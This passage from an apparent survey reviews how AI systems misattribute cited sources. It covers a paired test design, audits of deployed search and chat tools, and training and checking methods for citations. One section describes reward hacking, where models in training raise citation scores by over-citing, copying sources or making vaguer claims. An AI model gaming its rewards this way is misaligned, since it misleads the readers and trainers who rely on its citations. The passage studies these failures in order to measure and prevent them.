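| Date | The August 2024 revision of Jordan Harris's page, with a question about his team on 1 September 2024 | The same page, with a question about 1 September 2025 |
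| Entity | Alder's non-disclosure agreement, with a question about one of its clauses | The same question, with Birch's agreement |
| Event | A notice about a burst water main, with a question about the burst main | The same notice, with a question about a chemical spill that week |
| Origin | The water company's notice, with a question about what the company advised | The same question, with a council notice that gives the same advice |

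Suppose a system takes the test with 100 pairs of each kind. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Kind of error | Controls correct | Edited versions with a misattribution | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 92 | 40 | 54 |
| Entity | 90 | 15 | 76 |
| Event | 91 | 30 | 62 |
| Origin | 88 | 55 | 38 |

For dates, the system got 92 controls and 60 edited versions right, but it got both right in only 54 pairs. It does worst on origin, which the last column's average of 57.5 would not show. Its developers should therefore probably first check whether the model is shown who published each document.

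Scoring by pairs keeps a system from earning points by always citing the document or never citing it. The first approach fails every edited version and the second fails every control, so both score 0. A system that answered every question correctly but cited the document in a random half of cases would score about 25.

The test also needs no judge model to assess support, because its author knows in advance which document fits. A program can read the source field and compare the answer with a list of accepted answers.

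With 100 pairs, a misattribution rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Halving that margin takes about 400 pairs. The tester should also run some controls twice without changing anything. If the citation changes in 3% of those reruns, an equally small difference after an edit is not evidence that the edit had an effect.

The hardest part of the proposed test is confirming that a document no longer fits after an edit. An old rule may still be in force on the new date, so somebody has to check every pair, and that work would limit the test to subjects with good records. Invented documents would take less work, but models may reject them for being implausible rather than for not fitting, as they did with absurd dates in the study by Abbas and colleagues.

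A good answer to the edited version may also cite the document properly. For example, it might say that Harris played for Columbus in August 2024 but that the page does not cover 2025. The separate source field should keep most such answers from being wrongly flagged, but it makes the test less like ordinary use.

Developers could train a system to leave the source blank whenever a question contains a date or two company names. To detect this, the test should include harmless edits, such as changing the date in the Harris question from 1 September to 1 October 2024. The same page applies on both dates, so a system that stops citing it after the edit is reacting to the form of the question.

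Finally, the score doesn't measure how often a model makes this error in everyday use. The tester chooses the document, so the test doesn't cover the search for it, and real users ask about near-identical contracts less than half the time. A correct pair also doesn't prove that the model took its answer from the document rather than from memory.

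## How often deployed systems misattribute real sources

Published estimates of how often AI systems misattribute real sources range from about one claim in nine to more than half of all citations. Some of that range reflects differences between systems, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted. Even two studies of the same product have found very different rates.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

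AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for 7,583. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and check each one against the pages its overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

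The true rate could be lower. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also caused false alarms because forecasts changed before the researchers saved the pages.

But the method is lenient in another way, because it passes a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supports it. It therefore doesn't count a citation attached to the wrong sentence as an error.

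Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result in September. They sent Google 3,611 health questions and used a small classifier called HallOumi to check each statement against the pages cited for it. HallOumi passed only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, human readers passed 67 and HallOumi passed 54. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raised the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%.

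That leaves about 43% of the cited statements unsupported, roughly four times the rate in the first study. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, while half of the trending searches were about sport. The subject doesn't explain the gap, because health had the highest share of supported claims in the first study, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

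Question difficulty probably explains only a little of the difference. HallOumi passed 52.2% of statements for the simplest health questions and 46.3% for the most complex, and restricting the analysis to short questions did not change the main conclusions. The choice of judge, and whether a claim is checked against every cited page or only its own, may well matter more. Running both judges on both sets of overviews would show how much these choices matter.

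The health study also found no relationship between how well citations supported an overview and how accurate the overview was by physicians' criteria. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Post-rationalisation would explain this, but the study can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as poor sources.

### Three scores for 761,495 citations

The largest study is *Verified Misguidance*, from May 2026, which released its data under the name CITETRACE. Its researchers put 11,200 questions to ten models from five companies. The questions were the titles of posts on 28 Stack Exchange forums, 400 from each, on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. The answers contained 1.27 million citations, of which the researchers could evaluate 761,495. GPT-4o mini classified each one, and the researchers turned its labels into three scores from 1 to 5, treating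 1 or 2 as a failure:

- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose suits the question. A promotional page is a poor fit for a factual question. The failure rate was 5.1%.
- **Suitability** is whether this kind of publisher is credible on this subject. A forum scores 5 for programming but 1 for medicine. The failure rate was 27.1%.
- **Fidelity** is whether the page bears out the sentence that cites it. The failure rate was 30.6%.

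Only the fidelity score measures misattribution. For example, a Claude model answered a question about exercise after giving blood by accurately repeating a fitness company's blog. That citation got full marks for fidelity but the lowest mark for suitability.

Most of the 30.6% are simpler failures than the abstract's phrase "distort their sources" suggests. In 24.5% of all citations, the page did not contain the sentence's main claim. The paper calls these "fabricated", although the pages are real. In another 6.1%, the page had related material but the claim belonged to a different context. Citations that exaggerated what the page said (7.1%) or reversed it (1.1%) passed because they scored 4 and 3 respectively. Counting them as failures would raise the rate to 38.8%.

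| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Answers with a failure of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
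| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 89.7% |

The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku took 13% and 32%, respectively. The researchers call this a trade-off between fidelity and suitability and attribute it mainly to each company's search system.

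The evidence for a necessary trade-off between fidelity and suitability is weak. Models from the same company mostly behave alike, so the ten models are closer to five independent cases. Perplexity's two Sonar models also show that fidelity can improve with little change in suitability. The reasoning version had about half as many fidelity failures as the other, while its suitability failure rate was only 1.5 points higher. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures.

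Some of the difference between companies may also come from how the researchers extracted the sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include material the citation wasn't meant to cover. For Anthropic and Google, they used text that each company's software had already linked to a source.

This could matter most for Claude. The paper lists "cited_text" among the fields read in the study, and in Anthropic's documentation that field holds an extract from the source page, not the model's own sentence. If the judge compared that extract with the page, it would nearly always find support. The blood donation example, which matches the blog almost word for word, is consistent with this. It would be worth checking which text the judge compared before concluding that Claude cites more faithfully than its rivals.

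### Missing pages and the 96% figure

The researchers' program failed to fetch 41.7% of the 396,670 different web addresses. The addresses it couldn't fetch accounted for 36.8% of the citations. Many sites, especially forums, blocked the program, and it also had trouble with PDFs.

The paper's failure rates may not be lower bounds. The paper calls them lower bounds because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources and were most likely to be missing. But the missing PDFs were mostly research papers and official documents, and the paper's appendix notes that losing those makes suitability look worse. The argument also doesn't apply to fidelity. The fidelity failure rate would have been about 19% if every missing page had supported its sentence, and about 56% if none had.

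The paper also gives two figures for the share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation, up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The results by model support the higher figure, since the worst rate was 96.1%. The 90% figure doesn't exactly match any model's result and may be left over from an earlier draft.

The researchers counted answers and did not observe anyone reading them, so neither figure describes users. An answer counts as affected if even one of its citations fails on any of the three scores, so one citation to a health blog is enough, even if it is faithful. For fidelity alone, the share of answers with at least one failure ranged from 35.6% to 91.8%.

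These shares depend heavily on how many citations an answer contains. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had nearly the same fidelity failure rate per citation. But Sonnet's answers averaged 12.7 citations that the study could evaluate and Haiku's averaged 5.3, so 62.9% of Sonnet's answers contained at least one failure, compared with 35.6% of Haiku's.

### Wrong papers in biomedicine

Jeong's June 2026 audit of biomedical answers, the source of the vaccine example, covers 4,863 identifiers from three open-weight models. Two judge models checked whether the sources behind the real identifiers supported the claims attached to them.

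| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong paper, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rates mostly describe that model. Giving the three models equal weight raises the first judge's figure from 15.9% to about 30%, but a third of that average then comes from GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97 citations. GLM-5.1 also invented identifiers far more often than the others, mainly clinical trial registration numbers.

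The audit could check only citations with an identifier that led to a record, and the judges read only each paper's title and abstract. A claim supported only in the body of the paper could therefore look unsupported. This probably didn't inflate the rate much, because a check of 149 citations against the full text found a rate of 16.1%.

The headline rate depends much more on how the audit treats partial support. The first judge found full support for 37.4% of the citations and partial support for 46.7%. The headline rate leaves out the partial cases, and counting them as failures would raise it to 62.6%.

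However, a person without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer papers as wrong than the two judges did. This person's agreement with the judges was weak to moderate (kappa of 0.29 and 0.51), while the judges agreed with each other fairly well (0.755). Until medical experts have checked a sample, the 10.6% and 15.9% are best read as based on two models' classifications.

Because the questions are unsolved, a model may also find no paper that answers the question and cite the closest one instead. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding misattributions, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen with ordinary medical questions.

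In the reference answers that a language model wrote for the paper's benchmark, nearly all the PubMed numbers were real, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claim, so Jeong did not use those citations for scoring. Anyone who trains or tests a system on model-written references should check for the same problem.

### Research reports

Systems that write long reports seem to do worse. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models and judged each cited sentence separately. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, with GPT-5 mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The three open models scored 24% to 51%, and most of their attempts did not produce a report with valid citations.

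The scoring is strict. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it or lacks any of its facts, or if the judge is unsure. Because of the rule for citations at the end of a passage, a model that cites once per paragraph will probably score worse than one that cites after every sentence, even if its sourcing is equally accurate.

The sample may be smaller than it appears. The paper describes 130 questions, but the success rates, such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 attempts and fit 30. If each model attempted 30 questions, the score for Pixtral Large, an open model, comes from five reports.

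Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. A model that searches more may also attempt more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

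### News

The Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 cases. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

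This test measures whether a tool can find the source of a given text, which is the reverse of checking whether a source supports an answer. Its overall error rate also counts both misattributed sources and invented web addresses. Grok 3's links led to error pages for 154 of its 200 queries, which a simple link check would have caught.

The study provides some direct evidence that these tools cite copied articles. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The researchers ran each query once, in February 2025, and the tools have changed a great deal since then, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

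The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU and BBC found significant problems in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, sourcing problems affected 31% of all answers, with a rate of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others.

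The 31% also covers more than misattribution. A guide that accompanied the study lists several kinds of sourcing problem, including hard-to-reach sources, invented links and wrongly credited syndicated stories. An answer with no usable source and an answer that credits the BBC with something it never reported could both count toward the 31%.

Coverage of this study has also misattributed a real figure. The ASIS International article gives 37% as the overall share of answers with significant problems in the EBU study, but that share was 45%. The 37% covers only the BBC's part of the study, down from 51% in the BBC's first study. A reader would wrongly conclude that assistants had improved that much across all 22 broadcasters, when only the BBC had an earlier result to compare.

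The published results discussed here do not include a second international round. According to DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

### Misgrounding in law

In *Hallucination-Free?*, the legal researchers Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) use the word "misgrounded" for misattribution. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a source for a key statement that the source does not support, and "ungrounded" if it gives no source at all. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for this would be misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning.

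In one study, legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their developers had promoted them as largely free of invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was either incorrect or misgrounded, so an answer that misstated the law without citing anything would count. The range therefore can't be read as a misgrounding rate.

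The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors in filings. The database separates invented cases from real cases that a filing misrepresented. Counting these decisions can show that the problem reaches courts, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

The count also very likely understates misgrounding relative to invention, because an opposing lawyer can expose an invented case without reading anything.

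### How often people get it wrong

People also misattribute sources. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 "quotations", meaning statements in medical journal articles that cite another work. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, and 8.0% seriously so. They found no significant improvement over time.

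Their 2015 meta-analysis had put the total at about 25% and serious errors at about 12%. The human baseline therefore also depends on which studies researchers include and how those studies define an error.

These figures can't be soundly compared with the 10.6% and 15.9% from the biomedical audit. A direct comparison would suggest that the models are about as careful as doctors, and comparing wrong papers with serious errors, probably the closest human equivalent, would suggest that the models are somewhat worse. But the journal articles had been through peer review, and their authors could choose what to claim and drop any statement they couldn't support. The models had to answer unsolved questions in one attempt, and a language model judged their citations mostly from abstracts.

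### What a fair comparison would need

Even if the studies asked identical questions, they couldn't be ranked by their percentages, because their methods would count the same citation differently. For example, the sentence about PwC said the company was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the cited press release contained only the $1 billion figure. Nobody has run this sentence through all five methods, so the following verdicts are inferred from their published rules.

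| Study | What the judge compares | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each single claim with every page the answer cites | One claim supported and one unsupported, unless another cited page has the percentage |
| Agnoli and colleagues | The whole statement with its own cited pages | Unsupported |
| *Verified Misguidance* | The sentence, sometimes with a neighbour, and one page | Exaggerated, which counts as a pass |
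| Jeong | The claim with a title and abstract | Partial support, which does not count as a wrong paper |
| Onweller and colleagues | The sentence with one page | Failure |

A fair comparison would give every system and a group of people the same questions, time limit and access to sources. The people should include subject experts who may use a search engine but not AI. Judges would then assess all the answers by one set of rules without knowing who wrote them, using each source's date, publisher and full text as it stood when the writer read it. They should record exaggeration, partial support and complete mismatch separately, so that readers can recalculate the rate under a stricter or looser standard.

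The researchers would also have to report uncited claims and pages that nobody could open, since the misattribution rate leaves out both. A system can reduce its misattributions by citing only its safest claims, and in the health study 20.8% of all statements in AI Overviews were factual claims without a citation. Pages that nobody could open need their own category, because excluding them assumes that they resemble the pages researchers could check.

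## Writing and training methods that tie claims to sources

A developer can reduce misattribution by changing the order in which a system reads, writes and cites, or by training the model to cite better. The order affects how easily the model's memory can replace what is in the sources.

### One question, three orders of work

Suppose a traveller asks in May 2026 when the ferry to an island called Norrey stops for the winter. Two pages are available:

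- Page 1, the ferry company's 2026 timetable: "The last sailing of the season is on 25 October."
- Page 2, a travel blog from 2022: "The ferry runs until 30 September."

The model read the blog in training and remembers its date.

If the system answers first and looks for a source afterwards, the model writes that the ferry stops on 30 September, and a search program then looks for a matching passage and finds the blog. The blog supports the sentence, but both are four years out of date. The timetable probably ranks lower because it conflicts with the answer. If the blog weren't in the collection, the program might attach the timetable as the closest match, even though it contradicts the claim.

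A model that cites while writing has both pages in its prompt and can take the date from the timetable. But it can also write 30 September from memory and cite the timetable for it. The larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested nearly always added a citation when they answered from memory. When they took a value from the passages, though, they cited a passage containing it 86% to 99.5% of the time.

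In the third order, the model selects the timetable's sentence and then writes only from that. The remembered date is much less likely to appear in the answer, and the program can attach the selected sentence as the citation, so the model can't give the wrong citation number. The model can still select the blog, overlook a heading that limits the timetable to foot passengers, or add a remembered detail, such as a reason for the closure.

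### From verified quotes to selecting first

GopherCite, an early system from DeepMind, attached an exact quotation to each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from a 280-billion-parameter model. The system wrote a claim, then a document's title, then a quotation. For the quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared in the retrieved document, so the model couldn't invent or alter a quote. Without this restriction, the model quoted exactly about 75% of the time after brief training.

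GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, so the quotation may be a post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quoted evidence was the reason for the claim.

"Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" (2022) describes a system trained on human ratings of whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Its answers met both criteria for 80% of the factual questions in one test set and 67% of the requests for explanations in another. The system could also decline to answer instead of citing the closest page it found. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

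Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, put the evidence first:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the documents.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. It writes each sentence from the next group and the sentences before it. The group becomes that sentence's citation.

Human readers found full support for 94.4% of the sentences in the new method's answers to questions, compared with 87.6% for a baseline that cited whole documents while writing. The new method did worse in summaries of several documents (79.9% against 89.3%), but its test was harder because its citations were about 11 times shorter, leaving readers much less text in which to find support. The shorter citations were also faster to check, taking readers 22 seconds instead of 47 for a summary and 35 seconds instead of 59 for an answer.

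The model's prompt marked the passages it had selected but still included the text around them, so the model was not writing from the selected passages alone. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in an adjacent one. Hiding the surrounding text would presumably keep the model from using those details, but it might also remove the information that identifies which company or year a passage is about.

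### Structured inline citation

In June 2026, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, introduced FullCite, which requires a document identifier and an exact quotation after every claim. Like GopherCite, it puts the claim first. They compared three ways to enforce the format:

- **Instructions only.** The prompt asks for the format and nothing enforces it.
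- **Constrained writing.** At each step, the software allows only tokens that fit the format and, inside a quotation, only text from the source.
- **Repair.** The model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly wrong, a program replaces it with the most similar passage in the document that the model named.

They also tested a system that answers first and then searches for evidence. The table shows how closely the cited passages matched the correct evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields.

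| Method | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Instructions only | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained writing | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Constrained writing | Gemma-3-12B | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Repair | Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Repair | Gemma-3-12B | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Answer, then search | Gemma-3-12B | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

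Enforcing the format usually helped a great deal, although Gemma did better on BioASQ with instructions alone. However, answering first and searching later (last row) beat every version of FullCite on two of the three datasets, ASQA and ExpertQA. It also did better at citing the right documents on those two, scoring 94 and 83, while FullCite's best scores were 81 and 66.

This doesn't show that answering first is safer. Each ASQA question came with only 1.6 documents on average, and the researchers had removed documents that lacked explicit evidence, so the search had few chances to attach a wrong one. A collection that included the 2022 ferry blog would be a harder test. The score also compares the cited passage with evidence for the correct answer, not with the claim the model wrote.

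On BioASQ, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two of the five documents, so a source's position in the prompt seems to affect whether the model cites it. If the model still hadn't produced a valid citation after three retries, the system returned "Cannot answer using provided documents." On ASQA, the retries failed about 40% of the time. Some of those documents may have lacked a quotable answer, but the message is misleading when they contained one and the model only failed to format its citation correctly.

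### Pointing only to supplied passages

Commercial interfaces can enforce part of this for developers. Anthropic's *Citations* describes an API feature that returns each citation as a pointer to a place in a document. The software splits documents into sentences, or uses chunks the developer supplies, and the model cites these passages. The software then extracts the cited text, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

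Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out invented sources and altered quotations, but the cited passage may still not support the claim. A model could write that the last car ferry to Norrey sails on 25 October and cite the timetable's sentence, which doesn't mention cars. It could also cite the blog, because a pointer to an outdated page is still valid.

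Anthropic's published standard for this feature therefore mostly concerns location. The company also reports that, in its own evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotes than prompting alone. Because this result only compares two methods, developers can't use it to estimate how many claims will lack support. For developers who split an answer into fields, the documentation recommends checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee either. If a field has no source, the developer's own program has to detect this and alert the user.

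### What a citation reward measures

Training can directly target which passage a model cites. In Khan and Bhuyan's comparison, rewarding models only for correct answers did not make their citations more faithful, so newer methods also score the citations.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a model a passage from a published paper with the citation removed. The model searches for the cited work and must choose one of the papers it retrieves. It scores 1 if its choice matches the original citation and 0 if not. This score is simple, but it gives no credit for choosing another paper that supports the passage equally well. The original citation may also be wrong, as many are in medical journals, and a model trained on such examples would learn to reproduce the mistakes.

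Longer answers usually need a judge model. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, calculates its citation reward as follows:

reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × validity

Support combines citation recall and precision, averaged over the report's claims. Validity is the share of cited identifiers that lead to a stored passage. If every citation in a report leads to a stored passage but none of the passages supports its claim, support is 0 and validity is 1, so the report still earns 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. The validity term discourages invented identifiers but not misattribution.

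Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, avoid a judge during training by removing text and measuring the effect on the model. Their reward compares how likely the model is to write the same sentence in two conditions:

reward = log P(sentence, given only the cited text) − log P(sentence, given everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model writes "The last ferry is on 25 October" with a probability of 0.2 when only the timetable is in the prompt, and 0.002 when only the blog is. Citing the timetable then gives a reward of log(0.2 ÷ 0.002), or about 4.6. Citing the blog inverts the ratio and gives a reward of about −4.6. If the model had memorized the date so well that removing the timetable made no difference, the reward would be 0.

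The reward therefore measures the model's use of a passage more directly than the passage's support for the claim. A misread passage could still earn a high reward, because the misreading depended on it. In practice, use and support seem to go together. Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already produce citations. For each sentence, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer those choices to its original ones. The combined score for citation recall and precision, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Repeating the sampling and selection after training raised it to 79.1, close to the result for Anthropic's citation feature. Answer quality hardly changed.

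In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (January 2026) combined rewards for answers and citations. They split each difficult search question into single facts that a complete solution should establish. A judge model checks whether the response names the people or things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the facts connect to the final answer. A wrong answer earns 0, while a right answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for supported facts.

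On BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for evidence got 24.8% right, compared with 18.9% for the same model trained only on answers. With half as much room for text, the gap was much smaller (17.9% against 16.0%). Rewarding evidence can therefore improve answers, but these figures don't measure whether the citations improved. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so a model could attach every citation to the wrong sentence and still earn the full reward.

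### Earning the reward without citing better

A model in training will learn whatever raises its score, and citing more is an easy way to do that. If it cites both ferry pages, one of them will probably support the claim. Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem because the citations their reward scored higher were slightly longer than the originals. They added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions were the same length, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. The table shows the effect on questions that need several documents.

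| Training | Citation precision | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, lengths balanced | 82.3 | 105.7 |
| 2,000 examples, lengths not balanced | 62.9 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 examples | 75.3 | 195.2 |

Training without balancing made precision much worse. Using four times as many examples also led to long citations and erased the gain in precision, which suggests that balancing delays the problem more than it solves it.

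Other designs also limit over-citing. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per response. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains models to mark their evidence on page images. It scores the final citation with the same overlap measure as CiteVQA, and this measure penalises boxes that are too large. If the correct region fills a tenth of the page, a box around the whole page scores only 0.1. The same box would get a perfect score if the measure counted only how much of the correct region it covers.

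People who rate answers may create the same incentive if they count sources without opening them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. 86% of the time, it gave higher scores to answers from models that had been through the later stages of training, mainly because those answers had more citations. Asking for citations also made these models invent far more of them, but did not have this effect on most models with only basic training. The study concerns fabricated citations, and Naboulsi concludes that it does not prove rewards caused the behaviour, since the models may have been following instructions.

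It is harder to prevent a model from claiming less. "The ferry stops in autumn" is easier to support than "The ferry stops on 25 October", but less useful to somebody booking a trip. Under the *DR Tulu* formula, a claim that the judge marks as needing no citation gets full marks for recall without one, so a model can score well on recall with bland statements. *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to correct its own first attempt, using three rewards. Two are positive only if both the answer and its citations reach a minimum quality. The third is positive if the correction is at least as good as the first attempt in both respects. These rules should make it harder to improve citations at the expense of the answer, or the reverse, but they don't penalize a vague first attempt that reaches the minimum.

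The third shortcut is copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights as *DR Tulu*, tells its judge that a fully supported statement and its source are "almost identical". A judge that took this literally would score a copied sentence higher than an accurate paraphrase. Copying protects against misstating a source, but a model that copies "The ferry runs until 30 September" from the blog still misleads the traveller. The judge's prompt has no field for the date or publisher, so the judge wouldn't detect this error, and training on its scores can't teach a model to choose a source from the right year.

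### Remembering where a fact came from

All these methods need documents in the prompt. Some researchers have instead tried to teach models which training document a fact came from, so that the models can cite that document without searching.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, to name the document that supports its answer. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each an identifier, and trained the model on both. They then taught it to answer questions and name the source, and tested it on documents not used in that second stage. When it answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time.

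This worked only if the identifier followed every sentence, or if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. When the identifier appeared only at the start or end, the model apparently linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because each fact appeared in only one document. Thousands of web pages give the capital of France, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have learned it from one of them.

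Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents, including Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, with their titles as identifiers. Adding titles alone to the training text did little. They got much better results by generating extra training examples, some asking what a named document says and others asking which documents support a statement. These examples made the training text about seven times longer.

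For questions about scientific papers, the share of citations that named the right paper rose from 2.4% to 32.6%. The model's answers scored 66.6 out of 100 for accuracy, so it often stated a fact correctly without citing the right paper. In a separate test on invented documents, the model named the right document 95% of the time when given the full text, but only 54% of the time when given a question and its own answer.

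The software let the model cite only titles in the collection, which prevented fabricated citations. The other two thirds of its citations for scientific questions were therefore to real papers that were not the expected source. A few of those papers may have supported the answer anyway, but the rest were misattributions.

Huang and colleagues also compared citing from memory with ordinary retrieval. Memory worked better than retrieval when the search was poor and worse when it was good, but combining the two generally worked best. A remembered title may therefore be most useful as a pointer to a document that the system can fetch and read before citing it.

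## Checking citations before a reader relies on them

Better writing and training still leave some wrong citations, so a system can also check its draft before anyone reads it. Take the traveller who asks in May 2026 when the ferry to Norrey stops for the winter. Suppose the draft says "The ferry runs until 30 September" and cites the 2022 travel blog. A full check has six steps:

1. Extract each claim with its citation. Here there is one of each.
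2. Open the source and confirm that it is the document the citation names.
3. Find the passage about the last sailing.
4. Test support. The blog gives the same date, so the claim passes.
5. Test date and origin. The blog is four years old and its writer doesn't run the ferry, so the citation fails.
6. Repair, replace or remove. Swapping the link for the 2026 timetable isn't enough, because the timetable says 25 October, so the claim has to change too.

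The research systems described below cover most of these steps, but none of their papers describes a test like the fifth step. Commercial products may check more or less than these systems do.

### How much survives each step

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that helps peer reviewers check whether a manuscript's references support its claims, and measures several of the steps separately. The prototype found 93% of the citations, even in PDFs, but obtained the full text of only 571 of 992 references (57.6%). That rate was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. An audit matched only 93% of the downloaded files to the cited work, so a checker may sometimes judge a claim against the wrong paper.

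The program's top three passages included the right one for 68% of claims when it searched a full paper and 98% when it searched only an abstract. On 100 biomedical claims, the model's verdicts were 73% accurate when it received the right passages and 64% accurate when it used the passages the program found.

On eight complete manuscripts, the program's verdicts matched one human annotator's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the program chose "partially supported" and the annotator chose "supported". Most claims in those manuscripts were well supported, so the 71% figure is a weak measure of how well the program catches bad citations.

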